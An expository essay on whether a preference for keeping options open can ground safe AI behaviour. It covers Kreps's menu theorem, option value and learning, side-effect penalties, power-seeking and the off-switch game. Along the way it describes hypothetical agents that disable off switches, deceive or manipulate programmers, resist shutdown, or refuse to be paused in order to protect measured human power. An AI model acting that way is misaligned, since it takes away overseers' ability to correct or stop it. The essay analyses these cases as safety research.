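# Can preference for flexibility ground safe behavior in AI agents?

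## The question and the concepts it needs

Economists use "preference for flexibility" to mean wanting to have more options open than one currently expects to use, and they have studied it in human choice since the 1960s. AI safety researchers came to a similar idea while looking for ways to prevent harm from AI systems. An agent (a program or robot that pursues a goal) might do less damage if its objective rewarded it for keeping options open, but it might also become harder to control.

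The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the short path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its designers wrote down a goal about the box and left out the vase. An objective gives no value to anything it leaves out, so even a tiny saving of time is enough to justify breaking the vase. But the designers may well want the vase later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) notes that a robot that has broken a vase cannot afterwards put flowers in it.

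The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase. But as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance, so a general rule is appealing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers a factory robot whose designers have given it a slightly wrong goal. They can correct the goal when they notice, but if the robot has already wrecked an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Losing the machine rules out many goals, one for every product it could have made, and the goal the designers should have specified is probably among them. The hope is that a robot that avoids losing the ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often keep the ability to pursue the right one, "even without knowing anything about it".

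Such a robot might gather options for itself, and it would have none if somebody switched it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to a definition of having options. Turner's theorems on keeping options open concern how many goals favor doing so. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot for having too many options. The penalty would discourage a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water. Applied naively, though, the penalty could also reward the robot for smashing the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

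### The terms

A **menu** is a set of options from which someone will choose later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, called menus "opportunity sets" and formalized the preference with two conditions. A menu is at least as good as every smaller menu it contains, and two menus combined may be strictly better than either alone. For example, someone who doesn't know at noon whether they will want steak or salad that evening may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only steak or only salad. A **taste** is one way the person might later rank the options. Kreps's theorem is about people who act as if they might later have any of several tastes.

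Computer scientists describe the robot's situation step by step. A **state** describes how things stand at one moment, for example "robot at the door, vase whole". An **action** is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping forward, and doing nothing usually counts as an action too. States and actions, together with known probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process, the usual model in this literature. Each state comes with a menu of everything the agent can still bring about from there, and this menu shrinks when the vase breaks.

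A **reward function** defines a goal by assigning numbers to states or actions. Suppose the robot's reward function gives 1 for reaching the far side and 0 before then. Designers commonly discount later rewards to favor speed, so suppose also that each step multiplies the reward by 0.9. If the short path takes four steps and the way around the vase takes six, the short path is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the detour is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The robot takes the short path through the vase because its reward function includes no penalty for breaking it.

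The **attainable value** of a goal in a given state is the most the agent could achieve for that goal from there on. For the goal of crossing the room, it is 0.66 at the door. The proposals for careful agents depend on calculating attainable value for goals the robot does not have, such as putting flowers in the vase. The attainable value of that goal is positive while the vase is whole. Breaking the vase permanently reduces it to zero but does not lower the attainable value of crossing the room.

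An **irreversible action** is one after which no later actions can restore the earlier state. Breaking a vase is irreversible, while pushing a chair aside is not. Much of what matters in practice lies between these extremes, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for agents, extends the concern to effects that are merely difficult to reverse. A **side effect** is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designers did not want. The two concepts overlap, but neither includes the other. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect, because an omelette requires broken eggs, while a robot can cross the room without touching the vase if it takes a little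 longer. A chair that the robot leaves across the doorway is a side effect that anyone can undo.

**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, serve most final goals, a final goal being something that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offers a homely human example, the tax return. People with quite different aims in life file one, because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly all those aims. For a machine the stock example is survival. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, repeat a line of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead; a coffee-fetching robot needs no survival instinct to have a reason to stay switched on. Keeping one's options open is on the usual list of convergent means too, as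 Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. Here "instrumental convergence" means only the first claim. What an agent does depends on everything else in its objective. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

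**Corrigibility** is an agent's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require at least four things of a corrigible agent: it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off; it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers; it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them; and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. If an operator reaches for the stop button when the robot is halfway across the room, a corrigible robot does not block the way. It also does not hide the pieces of the vase under the carpet beforehand so that the operator sees no reason to press the button. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) similarly require the agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately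 influencing the overseer.

### Whose options, whose uncertainty, whose choice

In the restaurant, the same person has the options, is unsure what they will want that evening, and picks the dish. With the robot, different parties can fill these roles, and an argument that holds for the diner may then fail.

A measure of options must specify whose options it counts. In the diner example, the diner is the only candidate. Most of the early work on side effects counts the agent's options. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that this work looks only at how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make much the same objection to two measures of impact that later became famous. Suppose an agent in a workshop takes a tool from the shed and carries it around all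 day, long after it has finished with it. The agent gives up none of its own options, but everyone else who needs the tool has to wait. Switching the agent off closes every option it had and may well reopen some for the people in the workshop.

The cases differ in who is uncertain and about what. The diner is unsure of their own later tastes. In Turner and colleagues' factory, the designers doubt the reward function they wrote and account for that doubt by adding a penalty to the robot's objective. The robot itself need not be uncertain about anything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot is unsure how much a human would like its plan. Tarsney considers an observer trying to predict an agent without knowing its final goals. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about what people actually want and works from a broad range of goals they might have.

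These cases can look identical mathematically because they all involve many possible goals at once. Suppose there are just two goals, one that needs the vase and one that does not, each with a weight of one half and no discounting. While the vase is whole, a robot could fully achieve either goal, so the average attainable value is 1. Once the vase breaks, the average falls to one half. This drop gives the robot a reason to walk around the vase if the weights express its own doubt about which goal it will have to serve, but not if they express an onlooker's ignorance about a robot that has no use for vases.

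Even an uncertain agent may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers tell it to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans. The programmers expect to steer it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has a reason to find out. But it has no doubt that it should maximize this kind of satisfaction, so Soares and colleagues would still expect it to resist anyone trying to turn it off to stop the drugging.

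The remaining question is who makes the later choice. The diner who keeps both dishes available is also the one who will order. Designers who hope to recover from a mistake, however, intend to choose a new goal themselves and have the robot carry it out. Similarly, in the off-switch game, the human decides whether the robot's plan goes ahead. But a robot could keep its options open and then choose among them by its present goal. If it leaves the vase whole and locks the room, for example, the option of using the vase still exists, though the designers cannot take it.

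### The test

A preference for open options would count as a foundation for safe behavior if an objective built on it met three conditions. It should

1. give the agent a reason to avoid irreversible harm;
2. work without knowledge of the correct goal;
3. give the agent no reason to seek power or resist correction.

Each condition is fairly easy to meet if one ignores the others. A penalty for breaking vases gives the robot a reason to spare them, but somebody had to know that vases matter. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), goals that concern the world at most one step ahead are often corrigible, with some loss of performance. Such goals ignore the fact that somebody will want to arrange flowers next week. A flat ban on making the starting state unreachable would protect the vase without any knowledge of the correct goal, but it would also forbid making an omelette, because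 eggs can't be unbroken. The condition therefore covers only irreversible harm, not all irreversible change. A robot that never moves would probably meet all three conditions, so they are at best necessary, and a serious candidate must also complete its task of moving the box across the room.

The third condition is about reasons because of an argument by Soares and colleagues. They compare leaving an agent with a reason to deceive its programmers, then adding penalties for deception, to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent that still has the reason will look for forms of deception that the penalties don't cover, and a capable agent may find one. It is better if the agent has no reason to look. Thorstad's caution also applies here. An objective that gives an agent some reason to seek power fails the condition, but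 this alone does not show that the agent would seize any, since it may have other aims that weigh more.

Avoiding irreversible harm and accepting correction depend on each other in practice. A new instruction about the vase is useless once the vase is broken, and an intact vase is of little help if the robot ignores new instructions. An agent that protects people's options will not necessarily accept correction, even though the ability to stop a machine is itself one of those options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective built entirely around human power, and acknowledges that an AI system pursuing it might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. The system would refuse only where this increased total human power as the system measures it, and the paper leaves open whether such refusals should count as a fault.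 Under the third condition they do, because the operator who wants to pause the system may be the only person in a position to notice that it is measuring the wrong thing.

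## Kreps's theorem on wanting more options

Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, made an early attempt to formalize the wish to leave later choices open. In the proceedings of a Pontifical Academy of Sciences meeting, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans explained that the choice might be between different goods at the same date or between different ways of spreading the same goods over time. One example from the discussion there was capital equipment that can serve more kinds of production, which a planner might prefer even if it is not the most economical. Koopmans admitted in the same discussion that the formal work had not got very far.

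Kreps starts with a finite list of options and one person's ranking of all the menus that can be formed from it. The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive. The theory does not include what the person later picks from a menu.

### The standard model and two weaker axioms

In the standard model of choice, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Kreps states this as condition (1.2): if menu x is at least as good as menu x′, then x is exactly as good as x and x′ combined. For example, a diner who is sure of wanting steak gains nothing when the restaurant adds chicken to the menu.

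Suppose a diner values the menu {steak} at 0.9, {chicken} at 0.1 and {steak, chicken} at 1. Under (1.2), the combined menu would be worth only 0.9, the value of its best dish. A single ranking of the dishes therefore can't explain the extra 0.1, but two rankings can. Perhaps the diner expects to want steak on nine evenings out of ten and chicken on the tenth, and values the dish they want at 1 and the other at 0. Steak alone is then worth 0.9 on average, chicken alone 0.1, and the combined menu 1.

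Kreps replaces (1.2) with two weaker conditions. Under the first, monotonicity (1.3), a menu is at least as good as every menu it contains. Under the second, (1.5), if adding x′ to x leaves the diner no better off, then adding x′ to x combined with any further menu x″ also leaves them no better off. In symbols, x ~ x ∪ x′ implies x ∪ x″ ~ x ∪ x′ ∪ x″, where ∪ combines menus and ~ means indifference. The idea is that if chicken adds nothing to steak, then steak must be at least as good as chicken on every evening the diner can imagine, and adding fish to the menu does not change that.

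A ranking can be monotone and still violate (1.5). Take three options a, b and c, and let every menu be worth 1 except the full menu {a, b, c}, which is worth 2. The ranking is monotone because adding options never makes a menu worse. But adding b to {a} leaves its value at 1, while adding b to {a, c} raises its value from 1 to 2, which (1.5) rules out.

A sensible person could have preferences that produce these numbers. For example, a host may expect a guest who has one of three possible tastes. Each of three dishes is worth 2 to a different taste and 1 to the other two, and the host judges a menu by the taste it serves worst. With one or two dishes, at least one taste gets only 1, while the full menu gives every taste 2. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) points out that Kreps's conditions exclude this way of judging menus.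 This restriction matters to anyone who wants a cautious machine to judge its options by the worst case.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that a ranking of menus satisfies (1.3) and (1.5) if and only if there are a finite set S of tastes, and a number U(b, s) for each option b under each taste s, such that the person ranks menus by

V(x) = Σ_{s ∈ S} max_{b ∈ x} U(b, s).

A menu's value is the value of its best item under each taste, added up over all the tastes. The steak and chicken diner has two tastes. Steak is worth 0.9 and chicken 0 under the first, while chicken is worth 0.1 and steak 0 under the second.

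Theorem 1′ gives an ordinal version. The person need not add the best values for each taste, but may combine them in any way that ranks a menu strictly higher when it does better for one taste and no worse for the rest. Both theorems allow the same rankings, so requiring addition does not restrict which rankings are possible. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person who multiplies the best values for two tastes and adds the best value for a third. Adding the best values for a different set of three tastes produces the same ranking.

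The short half of the proof shows that anyone who values menus by the formula satisfies (1.3) and (1.5). Enlarging a menu cannot lower any of the maxima, so (1.3) holds. If x′ adds nothing to x, then under every taste x already has something at least as good as anything in x′. This remains true when x″ is added to x, so x′ still adds nothing and (1.5) holds.

To prove the other half, we must construct tastes from a ranking of menus alone. A menu x **dominates** x′ if adding x′ to x does not raise its value. This is more demanding than ranking higher. {Steak} ranks above {chicken} but does not dominate it, because adding chicken raises the value from 0.9 to 1. If x dominates both x′ and x″, then x is as good as x ∪ x″, which by (1.5) is as good as x ∪ x′ ∪ x″, so x dominates x′ ∪ x″. The union of all the menus x dominates is therefore the largest menu it dominates. In the ranking of a, b and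 c above, {a} has no such largest menu, because it dominates {b} and {c} but not {b, c}.

The proof defines a taste for each largest dominated set, giving 0 to every item in the set and 1 to every item outside it. A menu scores 0 under that taste exactly when all its items are in the set. Suppose x scores at least as well as x′ under every such taste. Since x lies inside its own largest dominated set, it scores 0 under the corresponding taste. So x′ must also score 0 under that taste, which means that x dominates x′. Then x is as good as x ∪ x′, which by monotonicity is at least as good as x′. If x and x′ were equally good, x′ would also dominate x, and their scores would be identical under every taste. So a menu that scores higher than another under some taste and lower under none is strictly better, as Theorem 1′ states.

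To get the sum in Theorem 1, we give each taste a weight. A menu's value is then the total of all the weights minus the weight of each largest dominated set that contains it. We choose the weights from the highest-ranked of these sets down, so that the amount subtracted is the same for sets of equal rank and greater for lower-ranked sets. The weights can always be positive because a set that contains another of these sets ranks strictly above it, so its weight is already fixed when we choose the smaller set's weight. For the diner, {steak} and {chicken} are each their own largest dominated set. The taste built from {steak} cares only about chicken and gets a weight of 0.1, while the taste built from {chicken} cares only about steak and gets 0.9. The full menu yields a third taste, which gives 0 to everything and can be dropped. The menu {steak} is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, as required.

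### What the theorem leaves out

The tastes in this proof are artifacts of its construction, and the diner need not actually divide all dishes into acceptable and worthless. Kreps calls the approach exclusively descriptive. The theorem shows that a person whose ranking of menus obeys the axioms behaves as if uncertain about future tastes, but it doesn't show that they are uncertain or give them a reason to rank menus that way.

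Kraus and Sagi (2002), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, make the same point. Kreps's axioms allow for a person who likes long menus regardless of what is on them, and nothing connects the ranking of menus with what the person eventually picks. Kraus and Sagi start instead from someone who can rank only some future options against each other, and who will not later choose anything they were earlier willing to give up. Such a person values flexibility because options they cannot yet rank are worth keeping. This comes closer to a reason for keeping options open, but it requires an incomplete ranking. A robot with a reward function has a complete ranking, because the function gives every outcome a number.

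The axioms are also weaker than they may look. The standard diner, who judges each menu by its best item, satisfies both with a single taste. So does the robot that cares only about getting its box across the room, and this robot values its menu equally before and after the vase breaks. Monotonicity only rules out preferring the smaller menu. To strictly prefer the larger one, the robot needs a second taste that values flowers, which the axioms don't require it to have.

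Kreps starts with a preference and recovers tastes from it, whereas designers would start with a collection of possible goals, treat each as a taste, and have the robot value its menus by the formula. They need only the quick half of the proof for that. The theorem doesn't help them choose the goals and the weights, which is the hard part of their job.

The possible future tastes in Kreps's formula can be replaced by possibilities about which options will be available. Barberà and Grodal (2011), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, consider someone who knows what they like but is unsure which options will survive until the time of choice. Suppose steak is worth 1 and chicken 0.5 every evening, and the kitchen runs out of steak one evening in ten. The menu {steak} is worth 0.9, {chicken} is worth 0.5, and the menu with both is worth 0.95, because chicken is a useful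 fallback. These values fit Kreps's formula, with "steak available" and "steak sold out" in place of the two tastes. An observer who saw only the diner's ranking of menus therefore could not tell whether the diner was unsure about their own future tastes or about what the kitchen would have.

### Pinning down the tastes

Even if the uncertainty is about tastes, Kreps's theorem does not determine which tastes. Dekel and colleagues show this with a person who prefers any longer menu to any shorter one. With three dishes, either half of the following table produces that ranking.

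| | Steak | Chicken | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First account, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First account, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second account, taste 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second account, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second account, taste 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first account, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both accounts rank the menus in the same order, but they have no taste in common. In the first, the diner always has one favorite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while in the second the diner is never indifferent. Combining all six tastes gives a third account of the same person, so the number of tastes doesn't measure how uncertain someone is.

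The remedy is to offer menus of lotteries. A lottery is a dish settled by chance, such as a coin toss between chicken and fish. Under each taste, the diner values it at the average of the dishes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call a taste that works this way an expected-utility preference. A menu of steak and a coin toss between chicken and fish is worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 5, under the first account and 2 + 1 + 1.5, or 4.5, under the second. Suppose we add a coin toss between steak and chicken. Under the first account the menu is still worth 5, because no taste values the new toss above the best item already there. Under the second account, taste 2 values the new toss at 1.5, more than either of the other items, so the menu's value rises to 5. We can therefore tell the two accounts apart by asking the diner whether the extra toss makes the menu better.

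Dekel and colleagues prove that this works in general. They assume that the ranking of menus is complete, transitive and continuous, that the diner prefers some menus to others, and that being allowed to toss coins between items already on the menu makes the diner neither better nor worse off. Such a diner acts as if they had a set of possible expected-utility tastes, and if that set is finite, it is the only one that fits the ranking.

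The argument is geometrical. With three dishes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and the lotteries that an expected-utility taste ranks equally lie along a straight line. Suppose two accounts describe the same diner, but the second includes a taste that the first does not. A menu can be drawn as a polygon with one side along such a line for each taste in either account. Moving only the disputed taste's side outward gives that taste a better best lottery, while every other taste's best lottery stays at the same level. Under the first account, the diner is therefore indifferent between the two polygons. The second account describes the same diner, so it must give the disputed taste's gain no weight. This holds for essentially any comparison in which only that taste gains, so the taste does not belong in the second account.

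With the tastes fixed, people can be compared. If one person strictly values an addition to a menu whenever another person does, the first person's set of tastes that favor flexibility includes all of the second's. Kreps's condition (1.5) still holds in the larger setting whenever the diner combines tastes in the strictly increasing way of Theorem 1′. In a corrigendum to the paper, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) gave examples showing that the original independence axiom behind the ordinal version and the original continuity axiom behind the additive version were too weak, and supplied stronger ones.

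Dekel and colleagues wanted to go beyond refining Kreps's theorem and model unforeseen contingencies, where a person knows that their picture of the world is incomplete but cannot list what is missing. The person need not imagine the events that might make them want fish, as long as their ranking of menus allows for the possibility that they will want it. This looks promising for designers who cannot list everything they care about. But the person must still know what all the options are. Dekel and colleagues name this as the assumption most worth relaxing, since people also fail to recognize which actions are possible. A robot that does not know a vase can hold flowers has no such option on any of its menus, so it will not count the disappearance of that option as a loss.

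### Probability and strength of taste

Even when preferences over menus identify a person's tastes uniquely, they don't identify how likely each taste is. The steak and chicken diner might want steak nine evenings in ten, with the right dish always worth 1. Or the two tastes might be equally likely, with the right dish worth 1.8 when it is steak and 0.2 when it is chicken. In both cases, steak adds 0.9 to a menu's expected value and chicken adds 0.1, so every menu has the same value. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) gives the general result that any probabilities will fit, as long as each taste's probability is above zero and the utilities are rescaled to compensate. Sadowski calls this the fundamental indeterminacy of both Kreps's model and its successor.

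The difference doesn't affect the diner's choices between menus, which depend only on the product of probability and strength. It matters when a diner learns more about the probabilities. If both diners learn that the two tastes are equally likely this evening, the first will value steak and chicken equally, while the second will still value steak nine times as highly as chicken. If an agent protects options by fixed weights, we can't tell from its past menu choices which diner it resembles, or therefore how it ought to respond to such news.

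Several methods can separate the two. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding something whose value does not depend on taste, such as money. If a diner's attitude to money is the same whether they want steak or chicken, money provides a common scale. Sadowski uses public events that carry information about taste. A retailer who does not know tomorrow's demand may know that high demand is more likely when consumer confidence is high. An observer can recover the probabilities from how the retailer trades flexibility when confidence is high against flexibility when it is low, provided the events are informative enough.

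Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, take the most direct approach, which is to observe what the diner orders. Their data are the diner's ranking of menus and how often the diner later picks each item. Two axioms connect them. If adding an item makes a menu strictly better, the diner must sometimes choose that item. Conversely, if the diner sometimes chooses an added item, and not just to break a tie, then adding it must have made the menu strictly better. To rule out ties, Ahn and Sarver require that the diner would still sometimes choose the item after any small change to it and to the rest of the menu. When both axioms hold, the same tastes, probabilities and utilities explain both the ranking and the choices, and they are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. Order frequencies therefore distinguish the two diners above, since the first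 orders steak nine times in ten and the second orders it half the time.

The same data can show that someone is wrong about their own future choices. When only the first axiom holds, the diner overlooks some tastes. They see no value in a restaurant that also serves fish, but on some evenings they order it. A menu ranking alone could not reveal this, because it reflects only the tastes the diner anticipates. When only the second axiom holds, the diner may value options they never use, which Ahn and Sarver interpret as a possible preference for freedom of choice itself.

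The overlooked taste is the worrying case for safety. A robot could rank its menus in agreement with Kreps's axioms and still break the vase because it was not given a taste for flowers. Observers would discover this omission only if people could still choose flowers, which they can't once the vase is broken. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge a related difficulty in their own setting: testing the axioms takes many observations, and a person who has been surprised by a taste will presumably take it into account from then on.

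### When a smaller menu is better

People also sometimes want fewer options, and economists were studying this before Kreps wrote. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), a person's preferences change between planning and acting, so while planning they may want to restrict their later choices.

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the example of someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger for lunch, but knows they will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. Suppose that, by the morning's standards, the vegetarian dish is worth 1 and the hamburger 0. If the person will certainly give in, as in Strotz's model, then a menu with both dishes leads to the hamburger and is worth 0, while a menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 1. Adding the hamburger makes the menu worse, so monotonicity fails.

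Gul and Pesendorfer also allow for resistance. They describe a person by two functions: u, which ranks the dishes when there is no choice to make at lunch, and v, which measures how tempting each dish is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max_{x ∈ A} [u(x) + v(x)] − max_{y ∈ A} v(y).

The person chooses the dish with the highest sum of u and v. The menu is worth the u of that dish minus the effort of self-control, which equals the gap in v between the most tempting dish and the chosen one. Let v be 0 for the vegetarian dish and 0.4 for the hamburger. The person eats the vegetarian dish, and the menu with both dishes is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This is still worse than the vegetarian restaurant, because resisting the hamburger took effort. If v for the hamburger rises to 2, the person eats the hamburger and the menu is worth only the hamburger's u, which is 0.

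Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with Set Betweenness, the assumption that two menus combined always rank between the two. Dekel and colleagues consider this too narrow. Suppose one menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another has the same healthy snack and a salty one. A person who might be tempted by sugar on some days and by salt on others could find the combined menu worse than either. Their model drops monotonicity and lets some tastes count negatively, so the person is better off when a menu has less to offer those tastes. Since the tastes are unique, one can say which make the person want flexibility and which make them want commitment. In Kreps's setting, by contrast, once one allows negative tastes, the same taste can count positively in one account of a person and negatively in another.

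The designers of a robot can end up in the position of Strotz's planner even if nothing tempts them. Suppose they value the detour around the vase at 1 and the short path through it at 0, but the robot, with its faulty reward function, prefers the short path. If the robot chooses the route, a room with both paths open is worth 0 to the designers and a room with the short path fenced off is worth 1, so they should put up the fence. The robot ranks the two menus by its own goal, under which an extra path can never hurt, so it has no reason to want the fence and some reason to get past it. If the designers choose the route and the robot follows it, leaving the short path open does no harm, and they don't need the fence.

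## Option value from expected learning, and the off-switch game

Kreps's axioms describe someone who wants more options, but they don't explain why. A few years earlier, economists working on the environment had argued that a person with one fixed goal should keep options open if they expect to learn something useful before they have to choose. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about whether to develop natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied it to a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners commonly replaced each uncertain cost or benefit with its average and went ahead if the net total was positive. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

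### Waiting for news

Suppose a planner is considering building a road through a forest but doesn't yet know how much people will come to value the forest. Building later means losing some of the road's early benefits.

| | Forest matters little (chance 0.5) | Forest matters a lot (chance 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build | 8 | −6 | 1 |
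| Wait, learn, build only if the forest matters little | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who compares only building now with never building will build. But waiting is worth 4, more than building now, if the planner will learn how much the forest matters before deciding. Without that information, waiting is worth only 1, less than building now.

The difference between 4 and 1 is the **quasi-option value**, which Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes as the value of learning given that one has postponed the decision. Here it is 3. Traeger's rule is to build now only if the expected net benefit exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to build later without any news. That sum is 3 + 1, so the planner should wait. (Finance has a different "option value", which measures how much the chance to postpone adds to the best now-or-never decision. In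 this example it is 4 − 2, or 2.)

Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. If building later were worth 3 instead of 8 in the good case, waiting would be worth 0 without learning and 1.5 with it. The quasi-option value would be 1.5, but the planner should still build now, which is worth 2. Whether to wait also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the planner can learn the forest's value only by building the road, waiting is worth 1 and the planner should build now.

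The rise from 1 to 4 illustrates a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to Hosiasson's work of 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Let f stand for an available action, E for a piece of news the agent might receive, and p(E) for its probability. Good's theorem is that

Σ_E p(E) max_f 𝔼[f | E] ≥ max_f 𝔼[f],

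where 𝔼[f] is the expected utility of f now and 𝔼[f | E] is its expected utility after the news. Choosing after learning is at least as good on average as choosing before. To see why, take whichever action looks best now. The agent can still choose it after any news, so the best choice after the news is at least as good as that one. Averaged over all the possible news, the original action has the same expected utility as before. The inequality is strict if the agent might learn something that makes another action better.

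The left-hand side has the same form as Kreps's formula, with possible pieces of news in place of tastes. A planner with one unchanging goal can therefore rank menus as the uncertain diner does. But the news has to be relevant to the goal. If a robot cares only about its box, news about flowers gives it no reason to spare the vase.

Good's theorem also assumes that learning does not itself lower the agent's utility or change its utility function or available actions. It further assumes that the agent will update its probabilities by Bayes's rule and then maximize expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, says the conclusion is "clearly false" without such assumptions.

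### When learning does not favor flexibility

The prospect of better information can make someone less willing to take an irreversible step, which economists call the irreversibility effect. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that the effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like whether to build the road. Better information can raise the value of waiting but never lower it, and it does not change the value of building now.

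When the choice is a matter of degree, a person who expects to learn more may keep fewer options open. In one of Epstein's models, a person divides their wealth among three periods, and saving in the first keeps options open for the other two. Suppose that savings carried from the second period into the third are equally likely to multiply by 4 or by ¼, and that there is no other interest or discounting. If the person values spending c at √c, the prospect of learning the return before the second period raises their initial saving from 72 to 74 percent of their wealth. If they value it at −1/c, which makes them more averse to risk, the same prospect lowers their initial saving from 71 to 70 percent, because they expect to manage their savings better later and so worry less about the future.

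Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, show that the direction of the effect is ambiguous for most utility functions. They also show that the effect may disappear if going back is costly instead of impossible. For example, if an investor can rearrange a portfolio later for a fee that depends only on the size of the change, better information has no effect on the portfolio they choose at first. This matters for robots because many of their side effects, such as a heavy crate left in a doorway, are a nuisance to undo but not permanent.

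Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the irreversibility effect, arguing that conditions other economists had thought necessary for it are only sufficient, and that the real exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Epstein's all-or-nothing result is enough for a robot deciding whether to break a vase it might need, but if the robot is deciding how much of its fuel to burn today, the prospect of learning could lead it to burn either more or less.

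### The off-switch game

In the road example, the planner who waits is also the one who later decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do much the same calculation with a human making the later choice. A robot has a plan and wants to maximize the human's utility, but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to them. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch;
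- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot defers to a human who knows what they want, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the human's veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

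In Kreps's terms, the robot is choosing a menu for the human. If it leaves the switch alone the menu is {go, stop}, if it disables the switch the menu is {go}, and if it switches itself off the menu is {stop}. There are two possible tastes, one that likes the plan and one that doesn't, so

V({go, stop}) = 0.6 × max(10, 0) + 0.4 × max(−10, 0) = 6,

while {go} is worth 2 and {stop} is worth 0. The combined menu is strictly better than either part, which is a preference for flexibility in Kreps's sense.

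The formula takes a maximum for each taste because it assumes that whoever chooses later will pick the best item. Suppose instead that the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, blocking good plans and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so the robot does better by acting when e is above 0.4. If e is 0.5, the menu {go, stop} is worth only 1, less than {go} alone. Monotonicity fails here because the robot, like Strotz's planner, foresees a bad choice later.

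The robot has a reason to defer only if the human's decision depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, deferring would be worth 1, while acting would be worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch.

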